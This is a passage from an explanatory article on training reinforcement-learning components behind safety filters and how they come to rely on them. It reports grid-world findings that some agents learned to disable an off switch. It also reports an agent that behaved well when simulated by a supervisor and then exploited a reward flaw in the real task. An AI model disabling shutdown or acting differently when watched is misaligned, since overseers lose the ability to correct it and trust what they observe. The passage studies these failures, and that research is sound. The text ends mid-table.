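# When designing an AI component to rely on its safeguard is the right choice

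## What it means for an AI component to rely on its safeguard

Many AI systems pair a learned component, such as a driving program or a language model, with a separate safeguard that checks its outputs and stops the dangerous ones. Engineers can train the component to be safe by itself and keep the safeguard as a backup, or they can train it with the safeguard in place, assuming the safeguard will still be there when the system is deployed. The second approach can make the whole system perform better, but it can also leave the component dangerous whenever the safeguard is missing.

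Suppose a car has to reach a stopping line just in front of a concrete barrier as quickly as possible. A program trained through practice controls the throttle and the brake. A separate automatic emergency brake monitors the car's speed and distance from the barrier, and brakes fully at the last point where the car can still stop. Engineers train one version of the program in simulation with the automatic brake disconnected. This version crashes many times and learns to slow down early enough. They train another version with the automatic brake connected. Because this version never crashes however fast it drives, it learns to drive at full speed and rely on the automatic brake to stop the car.

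When the automatic brake works, the brake-reliant car may well arrive sooner, because a program that has to prevent crashes itself usually needs to brake early to allow for its own errors. A perfectly trained self-braking program, though, would brake at the same last moment as the automatic brake and lose no time. If the automatic brake is disconnected, the self-braking car still stops, but the brake-reliant car hits the barrier at full speed.

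### The parts of the system

The *component* is the learned part of a system, here the driving program. The *safeguard*, here the automatic brake, is a separate part that checks the component's outputs and can block, correct or replace them. An *intervention* is any occasion when the safeguard blocks or changes an output. The *fallback* is the simpler or weaker controller that takes over during an intervention, which in the car is only full braking.

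A *safety filter* is a safeguard that checks the component's proposed action at each step and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one whose output is always safe and which leaves already safe proposals unchanged. A system can be unsafe before any accident happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. A filter therefore has to keep the system in states from which it can still avoid harm. For the car, this means acting well before the wall, at a distance that depends on its speed and braking power.

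According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters use an all-or-nothing rule that leaves the component in control until the risk estimate crosses a threshold. Some filters then hand control to a fallback, as the emergency brake does. Others compute the safe action closest to the proposed one, so a car going slightly too fast for its position loses only a little throttle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same structure to language models, building guardrails for generative AI from a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. The aim is to steer the model's behaviour back to safety instead of merely refusing. Hobbs and colleagues use the name *runtime assurance* for the general practice of monitoring a system in operation and overriding an unproven controller before it breaks a safety limit.

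### How a component learns behind a filter

Much of the evidence about reliance comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program receives the current *state* (for the car, its speed and its distance from the barrier) and picks an *action* (how hard to accelerate or brake). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts it to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the barrier task, the reward might deduct a little for every second on the road and a lot for a crash.

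When a filter sits between the program and the world, the executed action can differ from the chosen one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes the policy from the "empirical policy", the actions the system actually carries out. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter executes φ(*s*, *a*), which determines both the next state and the reward. At the braking point, "accelerate" and "brake" both lead to full braking and earn the same reward. The learner is therefore solving a different problem from the one it would face without the filter, and a good solution to this problem can perform terribly if the filter is removed.

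### Three meanings of "reliance"

Engineers use "rely" for at least three arrangements, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

*Conditional release* means that an operator lets a system run only because a safeguard exists. The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets outside users submit MATLAB or Python code to drive a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would be too slow, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and uses a safety filter to prevent collisions. The filter doesn't change the quality of the code, but without it the laboratory could not responsibly accept unchecked programs.

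*Delegation* means that a designer assigns a safety function to another part of the system. Runtime assurance does this by having one controller pursue performance while a separate mechanism enforces the limits. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Delegation also makes the safety case easier to manage. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safeguard does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they change that controller. But they intend runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

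*Learned reliance* is a property of the component itself. Training has shaped the component's behaviour around being corrected, so it needs the safeguard to act safely or to succeed. This kind of reliance is the main subject here. Conditional release and delegation can both exist without it. A Robotarium user may submit a program that has never run behind the filter and would avoid every collision without help. The designer of the barrier car can assign emergency stopping to the automatic brake and still install the self-braking program.

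A policy can also learn to rely on a safeguard that nobody planned to keep in deployment. A team may train with a filter only to avoid breaking its robots, then remove it for deployment. Langlois and Everitt consider a supervisor who stops an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but will be absent afterwards. In that case, they write, the policy "should not learn to rely" on the interventions. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between training, where the policy learns what its proposals lead to when a filter corrects them, and deployment, where nothing corrects them. One standard learning algorithm they trained this way collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

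Other designers accept the dependence openly. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy through its filter with no safety term in the task reward, so that the policy can concentrate on the task and adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method. Its robot policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A component's *demand rate* is how often it puts the system in a position where only the safeguard prevents harm. Policies like these may have a low demand rate, far below the barrier car's, but the design still assumes that the filter is present for the remaining cases.

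### The on/off test

The direct way to detect learned reliance is to run the same trained component with its safeguard on and then off, from matching starting conditions, and compare the results. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) based an experiment on this comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, where the safeguard is runtime assurance. They count an agent as dependent if it needs runtime assurance to behave safely and successfully in deployment, and they look for a significant drop in reward and success when they switch it off. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds for each configuration, and evaluated every finished agent 100 times, both with and without the safeguard.

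Any imperfect component does better with a good safeguard behind it, even if it trained without one, so a drop in performance when the safeguard is turned off does not by itself prove that training caused the dependence. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that adding a filter to robot policies raised their safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, and ordinary mistakes in the policies are enough to explain that difference. The test therefore needs a control, and Hamilton and colleagues provide one by running the same two evaluations on agents trained without runtime assurance. In one docking setup, these agents succeeded in about 60% of runs with the safeguard on and 47% with it off. A similar drop in agents trained with the safeguard would be weak evidence of learned reliance, but a much larger drop would be hard to explain any other way.

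Whether an agent appears to rely on its safeguard also depends on what is measured. In the same setup, agents that had trained behind the safeguard, with no penalty for interventions, docked almost as often without it (83%) as with it (85%), so they look independent if judged by success alone. But with the safeguard off, they violated the safety limits for roughly 155 steps of an average 230-step run. The control agents, which had no penalty for violations either, also broke the limits for about half of each run, so much of this probably comes from a reward that ignored speed limits and not from the safeguard. An on/off test that records only task success will miss these violations, whatever their cause.

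Chance also affects whether training produces a dependent agent. Hamilton and colleagues found that identical training did so with some random seeds but not others. A clean result for one trained component is therefore good evidence about that component, but weak evidence that the same method will avoid dependence when used again.

Outside simulation, it is often unacceptable to run a dangerous machine with its safeguard off, but the log of interventions can partly substitute for that test. If the component has no information about whether the safeguard is active, a run with the safeguard on is identical to the same run with it off until the first intervention. Switching the safeguard off can therefore add failures only in runs that would have contained an intervention. If the safeguard intervenes in 3% of runs, switching it off can raise the failure rate by at most 3 percentage points under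 the same conditions. The true increase may be lower, because some interventions are unnecessary. This limit is uninformative for the brake-reliant car, because every run contains an intervention.

### The tension with defence in depth

Safety engineers have long had a reason to distrust learned reliance. *Defence in depth* is the practice of placing several protective layers between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that if some layers fail, the others still protect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies it to reactors. *Defense in depth*, an NRC glossary entry, describes the aim as independent and redundant layers such that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". NRC (2016) justifies the extra layers as compensation for gaps in knowledge, since the unexpected may happen even after planners have considered every accident they can conceive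 of.

The engineer's diagram of the brake-reliant car still shows two layers of protection, a driving program and an automatic brake, but training has left only the brake to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft system with the opposite arrangement. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16 fighters, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its designers set it to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In May 2016, it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had passed out in a turn.

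Defence in depth is a less clear argument against learned reliance than it first seems. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the principle has eluded precise definition, and the NRC wording it quotes applies to the facility as a whole, whose safety must not depend wholly on any single element. A driving program that relies on a single brake plainly fails that standard, but the same program might pass with two brakes that have separate sensors, power and software, because protection would no longer depend on one element. Deciding whether a faster car justifies a small chance of having no protection also requires quantities, which the principle does not provide.

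### What the decision depends on

The barrier example has four cases.

| | Automatic brake on | Automatic brake off |
|---|---|---|
| Self-braking car | Stops, with some time lost to caution | Stops, with the same time lost |
| Brake-reliant car | Stops, possibly sooner | Hits the barrier at full speed |

The on/off test compares the two cells in a row to show whether a component depends on its safeguard. To choose between designs, engineers compare the cells in a column. The left column gives the *gain*, which is how much better the system performs with the reliant component than with the self-sufficient one while the safeguard works. The right column gives the *loss*, which is how much worse the reliant component does when the safeguard is absent. Both comparisons need a self-sufficient component trained as carefully as the reliant one. Otherwise, part of the gain will come from the self-sufficient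 component's poor training.

The remaining quantity is how often the safeguard will be off, which determines how heavily the loss weighs against the gain. A safeguard can be off for reasons other than a breakdown. Pilots can switch the F-16 system off, and it does not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a failure in a subsystem that supports it. One pilot in a study of its development thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Sometimes designers want to remove the safeguard because it uses too much computing time. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues measured a filter computation of 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time available for each control step. An average over all operating hours can mislead, because it also matters when the safeguard is off. An automatic brake that fails for one hour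 in a thousand is a much more serious worry if those hours fall in fog, when the car is most likely to need it, than if they fall at random.

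## How training behind a safeguard produces reliance

A learning program can come to rely on a safeguard even if it has no information that the safeguard exists. Training adjusts the policy to the rewards it collects, and when a filter corrects the policy's actions, those rewards come from the corrected actions. How much the program comes to rely on the safeguard depends partly on choices in the training code that seem like record-keeping details.

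### What the learner records

After the filter passes or corrects a proposed action and the environment responds, the learner stores the outcome, normally as the state, action, reward and next state, and uses it to update the policy. When the filter has corrected a proposal, the stored action could be either the one the policy proposed or the one the filter executed.

Suppose a vehicle's controller chooses a speed, and in its current state every speed up to 1 is safe. The filter leaves safe proposals unchanged and reduces anything higher to 1. Proposals of 1.2 and 5 then have the same effect on the vehicle and earn the same reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of 47 works, distinguishes four ways to record such a step. The table applies them to a proposal of 5.

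| Method | What the learner stores | What this teaches about proposing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 5, with the reward for driving at 1 | It is as good as proposing 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 5, with the reward for driving at 1 minus a penalty | It is worse than proposing 1 |
| Executed action | 1, with the reward for driving at 1 | Nothing |
| Both | The penalised record and the executed one | It is worse than proposing 1 |

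The first method credits an unsafe proposal with the reward for the safe action that the filter substitutes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on filters for discrete actions, or "shields", notes that the agent therefore "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", so the shield has to stay on after training. The paper keeps the shield on even when training penalizes unsafe proposals, because the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will never make them.

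Recording the executed action avoids the false credit, but it leaves the learner with no evidence about 5. The policy's behavior then depends on how the algorithm values actions that were never executed.

All of these methods are in use, though the last is rare. The survey compares 17 general-purpose methods that correct an action after the policy proposes it. Five record the proposed action without a penalty, six add a penalty and two record the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the filter only in deployment or have no entry.

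The type of learning algorithm often determines whether a component should train on the action it proposed or the action that was executed. *On-policy* algorithms update a policy from actions that the same policy chose, so they should do better with the proposed action, according to the survey. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that the policy didn't choose, so the executed action suits them. An engineer who switches algorithms to speed up training may therefore unintentionally change how much the component relies on its safeguard.

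### Algorithms that ignore overrides

Before learned reliance was the concern, researchers had looked for agents that learn as if overrides never happened. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a human operator with a red button. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The interruptions reduce the reward for outdoor work, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the button.

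Their goal was an agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to resist its safeguard, and for the same reason it cannot rely on that safeguard. If the barrier car from the opening example ignored its automatic brake in this way, it would choose its speed as though only its own braking could stop it before the barrier.

Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, they move that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the system takes next, which an operator may have imposed. Repeated interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the states where they happen but don't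 affect Q-learning's estimates in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions eventually stop affecting what Q-learning learns, under certain conditions, and that this is not true of ordinary Sarsa. They repaired Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis to almost any kind of override. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the action the policy selects is always the action that happens. Their *Modified-Action MDP* adds one element, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* occurs in state *s* when the policy is π. The policy as executed can therefore differ from π, the policy as written. For the speed filter, *P*<sub>A</sub> assigns probability 1 to a speed of 1 whenever π proposes anything faster.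 Because *P*<sub>A</sub> can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a program before letting it act.

In an ordinary MDP, the standard training objectives all lead to an optimal policy for the same problem. Once something modifies the agent's actions, they can lead to different policies.

Direct reward maximisation, as in evolution strategies, tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. It selects them regardless of why they score well, so it finds the best policy for an environment that includes the safeguard. The brake-reliant car has a good policy for that environment.

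Q-learning aims instead to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *R* is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E averages over the possible next states *s′*. The action *a* is the one that actually happens, and the maximum assumes the policy can freely carry out its best choice at the next step. The equation does not contain *P*<sub>A</sub>, so its solution is the same whether or not a safeguard exists. Langlois and Everitt conclude that a policy satisfying the equation is optimal for the world without the safeguard. For the barrier car, that policy brakes by itself.

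How Sarsa responds to overrides depends on which next action its update uses. If the update samples that action from the agent's own policy, Sarsa has the same solution as Q-learning. If it uses the action that occurred, Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. The first version ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, which contradicts earlier researchers' guess that on-policy algorithms adapt to overrides and off-policy algorithms do not.

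Ignoring overrides can be undesirable, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful ones. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the first version of Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. The evolution strategy and the second version of Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

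An agent can also adapt to a safeguard by learning to get around it. In a third experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent before each real task and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning tried the exploit in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor stopped it each time. The evolution strategy learned to behave in the simulation and use the exploit in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable, despite its lower reward, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

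These Q-learning results all assume that the algorithm records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the safeguard becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this change would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. By the same logic, it would teach the barrier car to rely on its brake. Using Q-learning is therefore not enough to rule out reliance.

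### Why a filter that never lets go breaks the guarantee

In the convergence proof for Q-learning, Langlois and Everitt assume that training visits every combination of state and action infinitely often, counting only executed actions. Engineers normally encourage this with an *epsilon-greedy* rule, under which the policy picks a random action with a small probability and otherwise picks the action it rates best. Behind a safety filter, the rule no longer guarantees these visits, because the filter may block a random proposal before it reaches the environment. If the filter blocks every unsafe action, the learner never observes one being executed, however long training lasts.

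Suppose the barrier car reaches the last point where it can still stop. Braking from there takes four seconds and scores −4, while accelerating would hit the barrier and score −100. Q-learning starts with every estimate at 0 and updates only the estimates for actions the car executes. Because the filter always brakes at this point, the estimate for braking settles at −4, while the estimate for accelerating stays at 0. Since 0 is higher than −4, the finished policy always proposes accelerating here, and the filter has to override it.

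If the engineers had started every estimate at −200, the same experience would again bring the estimate for braking to −4, but the estimate for accelerating would stay at −200, so the policy would brake. Neither policy has learned anything about the barrier, so whether the car crashes without its filter depends on the starting estimates the engineers chose before training.

The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Q-learning values a state by the action with the highest estimated value, so with a starting value of 0, the last braking point looks worth 0 when its real value is −4, and actions that lead there look better than they are. With a neural network, the starting values matter less directly, because the network estimates the value of an untried action from similar ones it has seen. If going faster has increased the reward all the way up to the limit, the network may well predict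 that going even faster would increase it further.

Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting an agent with certainty in some situations can stop it from finding the optimal policy, so they cap the probability of interruption below 1 and let the cap rise towards 1 over time. In one of their schedules, the chance of a random action at the *n*th visit to a state falls as 1/√*n*, and so does the minimum chance that an interruption fails to take effect. If both constants in the schedule are 1 and there are *m* possible actions, each action is carried out with a probability of at least 1/(*mn*) on that visit. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

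Sometimes letting an unsafe action through may be acceptable for a red button, but a safety filter exists to prevent such trials. With two actions, the formula gives at least 3.7 expected accelerations over the first thousand visits to the last braking point, and each one causes a crash. Engineers can accept those crashes in a simulator, but on a real vehicle they have to choose between a filter that always works and a proof that the learner won't come to rely on it.

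### Many proposals, one outcome

Most robot controllers choose from a continuous range of actions and use a neural network, often trained with an *actor-critic* algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good each action is. Training shifts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed how this training changes when a filter replaces each unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. The central problem, which they call *action aliasing*, is that the filter corrects many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

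In the speed controller example, suppose that the best speed is 0.6 and the reward is −(*u* − 0.6)², where *u* is the executed speed. Proposals of 1.2 and 5 both produce a speed of 1 and a reward of −0.16. A perfect critic that scores proposals therefore has a slope of zero everywhere above 1. If the policy currently proposes 5, nothing lowers its proposal, and the vehicle keeps driving at 1 although 0.6 is safe and better.

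Aliasing can thus hurt performance even while the filter is on. Markgraf and colleagues show this for one state of a quadrotor balancing task. After 50 updates with an unfiltered critic, the policy reached the best safe action. With the filter in place, the policy's proposals never entered the safe range, and even the corrected action was not the best safe one. With several control inputs, aliasing removes information only about movement directly towards or away from the safe boundary, so the learner can still improve along the boundary.

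If the best safe speed is exactly 1, aliasing does not reduce performance while the filter works, because proposals of 1, 1.2 and 5 are all optimal. Oh and colleagues proved that training behind a perfect filter can reach the best safe performance. Aliasing is consistent with this result because their theorem is about the filtered system and does not limit how unsafe the raw proposals can be.

A flat critic explains why a policy stays beyond the limit, but random exploration can also push it there. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed, and proposals are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation 0.5. Proposals above the limit of 1 get a reward of 1, and lower proposals get less. Raising μ makes the low proposals rarer, so it always raises the expected reward. The rate of increase equals the probability of proposing less than 1, which is 0.5 when μ is 1, 0.34 when μ is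 1.2 and about 0.02 when μ is 2. Training therefore pushes the mean past the limit, more and more slowly, and nothing pushes it back.

Without the filter, if exceeding 1 causes a crash with a large penalty, the learner does better by aiming below 1 to leave a margin for its own randomness. The filter removes the penalty for overshooting, but undershooting still reduces reward, so the learner now does better by aiming above 1, on the unsafe side.

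Exploration can help when the best action lies well inside the safe range. If the best speed is 0.6 and μ is 1.2, about a third of proposals fall below 1, and the better ones move the policy back toward 0.6. If μ is 5, a proposal below 1 is eight standard deviations from the mean, so in practice the policy remains stuck.

### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

So far the filter has been part of the environment, and the learner has had to learn its effects from data. Engineers can also build the filter into the policy as the final layer of the neural network. The critic then scores only executed actions, and the training algorithm computes how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two arrangements.

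Building the filter into the policy as its last layer gives the learner an exact description of the correction, but the filter can still block the signal the policy needs to improve. In the example with a best speed of 0.6, the critic's slope at the executed speed of 1 is −0.8, which correctly indicates that the vehicle should slow down. To update the policy, training multiplies this slope by the filter's slope. Changing a proposal from 5 to 4.9 leaves the output at 1, so the filter's slope is zero and so is the product.

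Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable performance is the same whether the safeguard is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The individual updates can also be identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and whose critic scores only states. The two versions differ for algorithms with deterministic policies. In tests with one of these, TD3, the environment version did clearly better on three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and navigating around obstacles. The policy version did slightly better on the fourth, balancing a pendulum, but several of its runs on harder tasks failed to converge.

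Their explanation is that a learned critic is only approximately flat above the limit, and its errors may leave enough slope to move the policy. But the filter's slope in the blocked direction is exactly zero regardless of how training goes. Penalising the size of each correction can restore a signal in both arrangements, though in the environment version it also changes what the policy optimises.

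Because of aliasing, the learner can't tell how far a proposal was from being safe, but the reward still reflects how the correction affected the task. If the filter responds to a speeding vehicle with a full emergency stop, the lost time lowers the reward, and a policy that slows down earlier may score better. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the robot policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides for this reason. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction interferes less with the task, but it weakens the learner's incentive to avoid triggering it.

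### Missing experience near failure

A learner can become reliant on its safeguard even if it avoids aliasing completely, recording only executed actions and giving unsafe proposals no credit. This can happen because an effective filter also controls which states the system reaches.

The shielding paper describes a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since 6 more litres might arrive before the valve can close. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low. The tank never overflows or runs empty while a controller trains behind this shield. The controller's training data contain no example of opening the valve at 95 litres, so they provide no evidence that this is a mistake.

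Filters that choose the closest safe action also distort the remaining data. The survey notes that they make the learner explore the edge of the safe range far more than the interior. For the speed controller with an average proposal of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 66% of executed speeds are exactly 1, the limit, and none are higher. Once the filter is removed, the first excessive speed can take the vehicle into a state unlike any in its training, where it has to guess what to do next.

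Gadipudi and colleagues identify aliasing and missing states as causes of failure, and their experiments help to separate the two. In tests without the filter on teams of three simulated robots, the standard algorithm, an actor-critic method open to aliasing, collided in 98% of episodes, while an algorithm that learned only from executed actions collided in 8%. Most of the failures in that setting therefore seem to come from how the learner credits unsafe proposals. When the researchers moved the same policies to teams of 16, both collided in every episode. That test changed the crowding as well as the filter, so it does not measure the effect of missing states alone. But collisions fell to between 2% and 13% for policies that had also learned from the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states, which suggests that missing states account for much of the failure.

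Restricting the policy's choices in advance does not fill this gap either. Some systems let the policy choose only from a list of safe actions, an approach the survey calls *action masking*. The policy never proposes an unsafe action, so there is nothing to correct and no aliasing. But the system still stays away from dangerous states, and the learner gets no data showing why an action was left off the list. If the list is removed, the policy's preferences among the formerly forbidden actions may be as arbitrary as the untouched estimate for accelerating towards the barrier.

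The shortage of dangerous experience can also affect a safeguard that learns from data. As the task policy changes, it may stop visiting the states where the safeguard's judgement matters most, and the safeguard may get worse at handling them. *FAITH* counters this by storing earlier unsafe and near-boundary experience and continuing to train the safeguard on it. The task policy, which relies on the safeguard, does not train on this stored experience. It updates only from its own current runs, which the safeguard filters.

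## What the system gains when the component is trained with its safeguard

Training behind a safeguard leaves gaps in what a component learns, so the complete system has to gain something in return. Oh and colleagues proved that blocking actions during training with a good enough filter does not limit how well the system can ultimately perform, although many researchers had expected it to.

### The filtered-MDP theorem

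The proof concerns a *safety-critical MDP*, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of failure states added. The policy must collect as much reward as possible while avoiding failure states with probability 1. The usual formulation in safe reinforcement learning is looser because it only limits the expected amount of violation, so a policy can stay within the limit and still occasionally enter a failure state.

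Oh and colleagues write Ω* for the largest set of safe states within which some policy can keep the system forever. For the barrier car, Ω* contains every combination of speed and distance from which full braking still stops the car in time. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ corrects only unsafe proposals, so it is the least restrictive filter that prevents every failure.

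The *filtered MDP* is the same problem with φ treated as part of the environment. The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** If every training episode starts in Ω*, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

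The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second part holds because a filter that never changes makes the filtered MDP an ordinary MDP. Existing convergence proofs therefore apply if their usual conditions hold, such as the component trying every proposal often enough.

The third part comes from comparing two equations. In the filtered MDP, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

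*V*(*s*) = max<sub>all *a*</sub> { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s′*)] }

where *s′* is the state that follows the executed action φ(*s*, *a*). In the safety-critical MDP, the best safe value satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>safe *a*</sub> { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s′*)] }

As *a* ranges over all the actions, φ(*s*, *a*) covers exactly the safe ones. For example, if a filter caps a vehicle's speed at 1, picking the best proposal between 0 and 5 is the same as picking the best speed between 0 and 1. The two equations are therefore equivalent, and because the discount γ is below 1, they have the same unique solution. The filtered policy also earns the same reward in both problems because it executes the same actions.

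The theorem promises nothing about the component alone, which may still propose a speed of 5 in every state.

It also doesn't show that reliance brings a gain. With unlimited training, a self-sufficient component, like the perfectly trained self-braking car, could match a reliant one, because the original problem has safe policies that come arbitrarily close to the same best value. Any advantage from training with the filter must come from how quickly and how closely a component approaches that value with the training it actually gets.

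### Imperfect filters

*FAITH* includes a task simple enough that the perfect filter is known. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The best safe behaviour is to move to the edge of the allowed region and stop there. A policy trained through that filter scored −219.40, almost equal to the calculated optimum of −219.37.

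An over-cautious filter lowers the score, because training through a filter can't recover reward from safe actions that the filter forbids. On the same task, the researchers also trained policies through a cruder filter that ignores the limit on acceleration. With a cautious setting, it kept 99.95% of runs safe, but the score fell to −241.39, about 10% worse. With a looser setting, the score rose to −187.46, but no run was safe.

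Some problems have no perfect filter. If a gust of any strength could hit a drone, no action is completely safe and Ω* is empty. Engineers usually deal with this by assuming a maximum disturbance, and the guarantee then holds only up to that maximum.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if a small probability of failure is accepted, no filter can in general be both safe and least restrictive. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability, each corridor offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted failure probability is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one corridor meets the limit, whichever corridor it is. A filter that allows both such policies must allow the fatal action in both corridors, so it also allows a policy that always fails. A safe filter must therefore block at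 least one acceptable policy.

The theorem also assumes that the filter never changes. *FAITH* breaks this assumption by training its filter alongside the task policy, although it keeps the filter fixed during each policy update. Changing the filter seems to have done little harm. On Car-Circle, a simulated driving task, the full method scored 19.20, and a new policy trained through the final filter, with no further changes to it, scored 18.46.

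Oh and colleagues used learned filters in experiments on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests. In Goal, a small wheeled robot drives to a target inside a walled area with four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot can safely slow almost to a stop. The other relies on a learned estimate of whether the situation is safe.

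With the simulating filter, the robot had no violations on either task during training, across five random seeds. With the learned estimate, it had some violations, but fewer than with two standard methods trained without a filter. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and on Circle the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than all the others.

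These comparisons don't include the training needed to build the filter. Its fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, while the task policies had budgets of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The extra training is easier to justify if many task policies share the filter, which they can do as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Adding the filter only after training

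Developers could instead train the component without a filter and add one for deployment. But because no filter overrode the component during training, it may keep heading for states that the filter blocks.

When a drone's policy steers towards a boundary and the filter pushes the drone back, the two may alternate many times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. Chattering wastes effort, and Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that it can also undermine safety. A predictive filter's guarantee depends on the error in its model of the drone staying within limits, and engineers may not have measured that error under such rapid changes of command.

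Changing the filter can also reduce oscillation near the boundary, without retraining the component. The 2023 paper describes a filter that minimises its corrections over the next ten steps instead of only the next one, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. On a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, this change cut the average oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

The following year, the same researchers changed the training instead. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) combined three measures: filtering the actions during training, penalising the policy in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and starting every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. In simulation, a Crazyflie had to follow a figure-eight in five seconds. The path ran slightly outside the permitted area, so a policy that tracked it perfectly would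 need correcting. The researchers trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. They then tested policies on a real Crazyflie, with five flights each.

The table compares the results. A lower command-change figure means smoother flight and less chattering. The maximum return was 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone.

| Training | Simulated return, filter on | Simulated return, filter off | Simulated command change, filter on | Real return, filter on | Real command change, filter on |
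|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
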